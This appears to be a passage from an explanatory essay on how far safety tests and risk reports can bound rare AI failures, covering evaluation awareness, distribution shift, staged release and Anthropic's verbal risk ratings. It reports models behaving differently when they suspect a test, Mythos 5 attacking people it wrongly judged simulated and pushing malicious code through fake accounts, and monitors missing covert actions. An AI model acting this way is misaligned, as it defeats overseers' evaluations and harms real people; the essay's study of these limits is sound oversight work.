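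The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, and that the fitted line continues beyond the data. Neither assumption would hold for a model that misbehaves only when a query contains a certain phrase, because its ten highest scores would look unremarkable until a test included that phrase. Unlike real attackers, the simulated ones did not adapt to the model's answers. The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the tests, while popular models answer billions a day. Each forecast is a single number from a line through ten points, without error bars, which Jones and colleagues list as future work.

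Testers can also search directly for inputs that cause the behaviour. This can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would occur. Testers may find a failure too contrived to occur in use, or miss a common one because they tried the wrong inputs.

### Tests that differ from use

More tests reduce only the error that comes from a limited sample. Suppose a system passes three million tests, but 5% of its real uses are of a kind that the tests never included. The tests alone can't rule out that it fails in all of those uses, so they can't show that its overall failure rate is below about 5%, however many more tests of the same kind it passes. This is the problem of distribution shift again, and language models may add to it by detecting that they are in a test and behaving differently.

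AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose a developer ran 3,000 independent tests without a failure, and the model suspected a test in 96% of them. If the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the other 120 tests provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't. The 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate then rises from 0.1% to 2.5%, and applying that limit to real use assumes that those 120 tests resemble it.

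This is the pessimistic reading, since a model can consider that it is in a test and act no differently. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 tried to separate awareness of a test from a change in behaviour by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Excluding 43% of the 3,000 tests would leave 1,710 and a limit of 0.18%. The 43% and the earlier percentage come from different tests and measure different things, and the limit changes by a factor of 14 depending on which one a developer applies. cheema objects that Anthropic's documentation for the model gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect on behaviour.

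A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse, although many people worry that it will behave better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In reconstructions of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A tester who dismisses bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was real would therefore discard good evidence, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise against doing so.

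Newer models behaved better in these tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. A lower failure rate fits both explanations. Repeating the same tests won't separate them; the tests would have to vary whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals because a model that recognises a test can adapt its visible behaviour. Tests of whether an agent flags its doubtful actions have the same weakness, since it may flag more of them when it suspects that someone is watching.

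Observing a system in real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but any failures are real. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared only in monitored use inside the company, after a 24-hour review had cleared it for wider internal use. The institute therefore favours releasing systems in stages. The 3/n rule can be used to decide roughly how large each stage should be. After n uses without a failure, the 95% limit implies that another n uses should bring at most about three failures, while a jump to 10n could bring 30. Staging doesn't help when even one failure would be too severe to accept.

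### What published release decisions state

Anthropic stated the conclusions of its 2026 risk assessments in words. In February it rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible", and in April it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as still very low, but higher than before. In August it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, and tentatively agrees with it.

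The August assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is structured as a calculation, which the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. The report divides misalignment into known problems, unknown problems that affect most of a model's behaviour, and unknown problems that appear only in certain contexts. It treats the risk from each as the product of three factors, which are roughly the chance that the problem exists, the harm it would do, and the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. But it rates the factors in words such as "very low" and "somewhat low", which can't be multiplied, and leaves one factor unrated. A reader could reasonably call both 10% and 1% low, but three factors of 10% give one in 1,000, while three of 1% give one in a million.

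The factors also depend on one another. Much of the argument relies on the claim that models are unlikely to be able to act covertly, so that finding no evidence of severe misalignment counts as evidence against it. If that claim is wrong, undetected misalignment becomes more likely and the safeguards become less likely to stop it. The report also argues that a misaligned model would probably try more than once and that monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt. If each attempt has a 50% chance of going unnoticed, ten independent attempts all go unnoticed about 0.1% of the time. If the monitor instead has a 50% chance of being unable to detect that kind of action, all ten go unnoticed half the time. Anthropic lists stronger covert abilities and more widespread evaluation awareness among the report's limitations.

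Outside reviewers have added some checks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing. The reviewers' organisation, METR, which evaluates AI systems, had much more access when it studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports significant uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

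Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate from that study as a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Readers discussing the blog post on the *Risk Report* quote Anthropic's threshold for this risk as double the rate of progress before AI assistance. The estimate doesn't settle whether the company has passed that threshold, but its upper end makes the uncertainty clear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar position on the company's July models, agreeing that catastrophic risk was low but finding it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

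Numerical test results don't help much if the decision rule has no numerical cutoff. In a biology exercise, graders estimated that matching the work people did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its next biological threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision, but objects that nobody outside the company can tell what higher figure would have changed it.

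Before a release, developers could forecast things that people will be able to count, such as confirmed unauthorised actions per million uses in the first three months. After enough releases, outsiders could check those forecasts for calibration, as they can with weather forecasts. They can't do this with a verbal rating such as "low", because almost nothing short of a catastrophe would contradict it. The best argument for verbal ratings is that a precise probability of catastrophe would be mostly guesswork and would look more reliable than it is, but developers could meet that objection by giving a wide range.
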